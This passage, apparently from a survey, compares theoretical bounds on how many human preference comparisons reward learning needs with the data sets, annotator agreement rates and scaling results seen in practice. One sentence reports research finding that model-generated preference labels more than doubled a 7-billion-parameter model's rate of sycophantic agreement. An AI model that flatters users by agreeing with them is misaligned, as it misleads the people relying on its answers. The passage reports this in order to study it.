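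The exponential can disappear if the reward follows a pattern. When the reward is linear in the 50 attributes and the learner can choose what to compare, the earlier bound of order d²/ε² applies even to the worst context. For ε = 0.1, this is 250,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and the link slope. Computation may still be a problem because, according to the paper, finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard in general. NP-hardness makes an efficient algorithm for every case unlikely, but it doesn't prove a lower bound of 2^d operations.

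Two of the paper's practical points still hold. First, the calculation of 18,400 people assumes that they are drawn at random from the whole population, but the paper describes annotator pools that are mostly Western and educated. If the people left out have different values, recruiting more annotators of the same kind doesn't reduce the resulting error. Second, the paper recommends that developers restrict the perturbations to plausible ones, ask for feedback where people are likely to disagree, and state openly which of the three goals they have relaxed. The first two recommendations supply structure that the exponential argument leaves out.

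In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Nayebi proves a lower bound for a related problem, in which N agents, including humans, must exchange messages to reach approximate agreement on M objectives. Once N or M is large enough, the agents cannot avoid some of this communication, however much computing power they have. Polling a random sample of the agents would not be enough, because the agents themselves must agree.

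## How the bounds compare with the feedback used in practice

Published preference data sets contain from a few thousand to tens of millions of comparisons. The theorems bound the number of human answers, but in some of the largest data sets most preference labels come from a language model, vote totals or a rule of thumb.

### Human labels and model labels

Early systems relied on people for feedback. To train InstructGPT's reward model in 2022, OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. A year later, Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million human comparisons of its own for Llama 2.

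Some recent open releases use models instead of people to produce preference data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, describes preference pairs that come from a heuristic or from a GPT judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 260,000 pairs in the DPO stage. In 125,000 of them, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the "preferred" answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the "rejected" one, and nobody judged either. GPT judged another 125,000, and the other 10,000 are synthetic conversations. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the same recipe, gives 150,000 pairs. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled in this stage, so labels produced this way can teach a behaviour that no annotator chose.

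*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. Human annotators took part in only one stage, which covers about a million pairs, and models labelled some of those using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) relies on hired annotators and is much smaller.

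| Source | Comparisons | Who picks the winner |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 33,000 prompts, 6–36 pairs each | People |
| Llama 2 | 1.4 million | People |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 40,476 | People |
| Wang and colleagues | 15 million | Forum votes |
| Liu and colleagues | 26 million | Mostly models, guided by human labels |
| *Olmo 3*, DPO stage | 260,000 | Mostly a heuristic or a GPT model |

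*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a multilingual set of human comparisons. *PLURAL* (2026) takes 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil from this set, using only those with prompts that participants wrote themselves. It also has about 18,000 rows of its own for each country.

### What agreement implies about reward gaps

Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of how large reward gaps are. If two people judge a pair independently and each picks the better answer with probability p, they agree with probability

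A = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p gives 2p − 1 = √(2A − 1), and the Bradley–Terry gap is log(p/(1 − p)).

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. *TaP* (2025), on automated preference data, found nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 prompts. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how language models should use what they remember about a user, asked ten participants to repeat their choices after three days.

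| Who agrees | Agreement | Better answer wins | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts on research reports | 71.4% | 83% | 1.6 |
| Two annotators in *TaP* | about 80% | 89% | 2.1 |
| One person, three days apart | 68.0% | 80% | 1.4 |
| The same, if first "much better" | 73.9% | 85% | 1.7 |
| The same, if first "slightly better" | 58.6% | 71% | 0.9 |

There were only 75 repeated choices, so the true rate behind the 68% could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%. The repeated choices are still relevant to the earlier worry that repeating a question gives the preference-to-reward interface (P2R) no new information if the annotator always gives the same answer, because these participants often changed their answers.

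The implied gaps are several times larger than the 0.2 in the two-answer problem. At a gap of 1.6, a majority of five comparisons is right more than 95% of the time, while reaching 95% at a gap of 0.2 takes about 270 comparisons. But agreement rates are averages, so we can't tell from them alone how many pairs are near-ties, and near-ties make the worst cases hard. For example, experts would also agree 71.4% of the time if they chose at random on half of the pairs and the gap on the rest were 3.2.

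The paper on research reports treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on its labels, but if the annotators err independently, the true bound can be higher. A model that always picks the better answer would then match a single expert's label 83% of the time if all gaps are equal, and at least 71.4% of the time however the gaps vary. The paper's model, at 65.7%, may therefore have more room for improvement than the 71.4% bound implies.

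Some published agreement figures are much higher because the developers removed disagreement first. The figures here use weighted κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, with partial credit for near misses. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.268 and 0.389 for two human-labelled data sets. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reaches 0.843 by keeping the three most similar annotations per task and dropping samples on which even these differ widely, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* reaches 0.890 after similar filtering. A learner that fits such data will infer larger gaps between responses than people's unfiltered answers support.

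### What more data buys

In an early study by Anthropic, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the accuracy of reward models on helpfulness data roughly followed

0.72 + 0.007 · log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about one percentage point. The curves for a summarisation data set didn't follow such a simple pattern.

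In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the amount of data under much tighter control. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the annotators, so the true reward was known. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and used each model to pick the best of N answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each M, they recorded the highest true reward achieved with any N up to 8,192.

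This peak reward grew roughly like √(log M). For the smallest model and noiseless labels, that curve had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The first two fits are too close to tell apart at this size, and log M fits marginally better with noisy labels, but returns diminish quickly under both.

Their theory explains why. Suppose the rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the learner knows nothing about the rest, so its expected gain over the base policy is at most

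s · √(2 · log(1 + 2M)).

Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this ceiling by only 37%, from 3.8s to 5.2s. Doubling it from 3.8s would take about a trillion comparisons. The full bound also accounts for answers that don't suit the prompt and for a limit on the policy's KL divergence.

This theory measures the gain over the base policy, while most of the earlier theorems measure the shortfall from the best policy. If the shortfall shrank like 1/√M, the reward would follow a curve a − b/√M and level off early. Aouad and colleagues didn't fit such a curve, but fitting one to ten points placed exactly on their √(log M) curve would give an R² of about 0.89. The measured improvement therefore seems slower and longer-lasting than the 1/√M rate implies.

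However, the number of prompts and the length of training changed along with the number of labels. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, and each model saw its data once, in updates of 600 comparisons. The smallest run therefore had two prompts and one update, and the largest had 1,000 prompts and 500 updates. Some of the slow growth may come from the variety of prompts or the length of training.

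With real preferences, the error sometimes doesn't fall as data is added. Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on their forum votes. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, the loss fell as a power law in the amount of data. On objective questions, only the larger models improved consistently, and on subjective preferences the loss soon levelled off or rose. One reason may be that the models learned early to favour longer answers and only slowly learned the exceptions, while some of the test annotators also favoured length. The training and test labels came from different people, so this plateau doesn't contradict a theorem that assumes the same reward function generated both sets of labels.

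The same team then fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter reward models on three smaller data sets, with and without the forum training. The last two columns show Arena Hard scores for the answers that each reward model selects.

| Fine-tuning pairs | Accuracy on human choices, without votes | With votes | Arena Hard, without votes | With votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 63.3% | 64.9% | 65.9 | 70.3 |
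| 100,000 | 63.2% | 63.9% | 67.9 | 72.1 |
| 800,000 | 66.2% | 66.8% | 72.4 | 74.6 |

With more than a hundred times as many pairs, accuracy on human choices was less than three points higher. The three sets differ in kind as well as size, so the rows don't show the effect of size alone.

Label quality can matter more than quantity. Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on their initial model, whereas about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. Reversing the labels of pairs that the curation had rejected improved the results further, so those labels were wrong more often than right, which random noise alone wouldn't cause.

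### Putting practical values into a bound

For linear rewards, the upper bound by Zhu and colleagues implies that about d/ε² comparisons are enough to predict reward gaps to within ε, ignoring constants, logarithms and the link slope. The table uses ε = 0.1 and a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

| What d counts | d | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 8 billion | 800 billion |
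| Features in the last layer | 4,096 | about 410,000 |
| An assumed effective dimension | 100 | 10,000 |

The figure of 800 billion is about 30,000 times the 26 million pairs used to train the Skywork models. With that many pairs and d = 8 billion, the formula guarantees an error of at most about 18. Typical gaps are below about 2, so a model that had learned nothing would meet that guarantee.

The parameter count is uninformative because the bound treats every parameter as a separate unknown that must be learned from the comparisons alone. But a reward model starts from a language model that already represents much about the text, and many changes to its parameters hardly affect which answer scores higher.

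If developers trained only the layer that produces the score, d would be the number of features in the network's last hidden state, which is 4,096 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The effective dimension is lower if the compared answers differ mainly along a few directions in the space of these features. The value of 100 is only illustrative.

The calculation of 410,000 omits large constants, so its closeness to the 290,000 curated pairs is not meaningful. Including the link slope raises the figure to about 20 million at a gap of 1.6 and about 9 billion at a gap of 5. The theorem also assumes that the features are fixed, but developers usually train the whole network, which changes the features during training.

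### Bounds that can't be computed

In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that many existing bounds can't be evaluated. Some depend on the complexity of the reward class, which is unknown for a neural network. Others contain the true reward parameters, which the learner is trying to find. Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards also has a term that doesn't shrink with more data.

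Their alternative uses quantities measured at the learned parameters. For each compared pair, one calculates how much a small change in each parameter would change the predicted gap. These responses form a d × d matrix, averaged over the data set, whose smallest eigenvalue measures how well the comparisons determine the least certain combination of parameters. If this eigenvalue is positive and the other conditions hold, the error in the parameters goes to zero as the data set grows.

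This removes the true parameters from the formula but doesn't give a usable number for language models. The theorem still requires limits on the reward function's derivatives, and for nonlinear rewards it holds only above an unspecified sample size. Chen and colleagues also call the bound "empty" when the smallest eigenvalue is zero. This always happens with fewer comparisons than parameters, because n comparisons can constrain at most n directions, so the bound is empty for 26 million pairs and 8 billion parameters.

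A zero eigenvalue leaves some combination of parameters undetermined, but this doesn't harm the policy if that combination doesn't affect the choice between answers. The pessimistic methods for fixed data can succeed in such cases as long as the data cover the best policy.

A test of the method used a simulated running robot and a reward network with 84 parameters. After 100 comparisons, the network ranked 73.4% of pairs correctly. Fifty more random comparisons raised this to 77.4%, while fifty chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96.4%. The numerical guarantee is still weak. With 150 comparisons, 95% confidence and the most favourable link slope, the version for linear rewards allows a typical error of about 3.7 in the predicted gap. The theory was therefore more useful for choosing comparisons than for deciding how many to collect.

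### What success with fewer labels shows

A worst-case bound still holds when a developer succeeds with fewer labels than it requires. The task is evidently not one of the hard ones for the algorithm in use. It may, for example, have the large reward gaps and informative pairs that make a task easy by Chen and Tan's measure.

Pretraining is another likely reason. In the fine-tuning experiment, training on 7,000 pairs after pretraining on forum votes gave a higher Arena Hard score than training on 100,000 pairs without that pretraining. The learner didn't have to infer what makes an answer good from the 7,000 pairs alone, because it had already trained on 15 million others, which a count of fine-tuning labels leaves out.

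The two-answer bound implies that a learner needs the equivalent of at least 81 comparisons of two answers that differ by 0.2 to reliably find the better one. If it reliably does so when annotators compared the pair only ten times, the rest of the information must have come from elsewhere, such as the pretrained model or comparisons of other pairs.

Benchmarks can't show directly whether a policy is ε-optimal, because they report accuracy or win rates and the best achievable reward is unknown. Disappointing results can reveal more about the theory's assumptions. The gains from curated data show that the model was not yet near its limit, so 12 million more uncurated labels should have helped if they had followed one reward that the model could represent, with only random noise.
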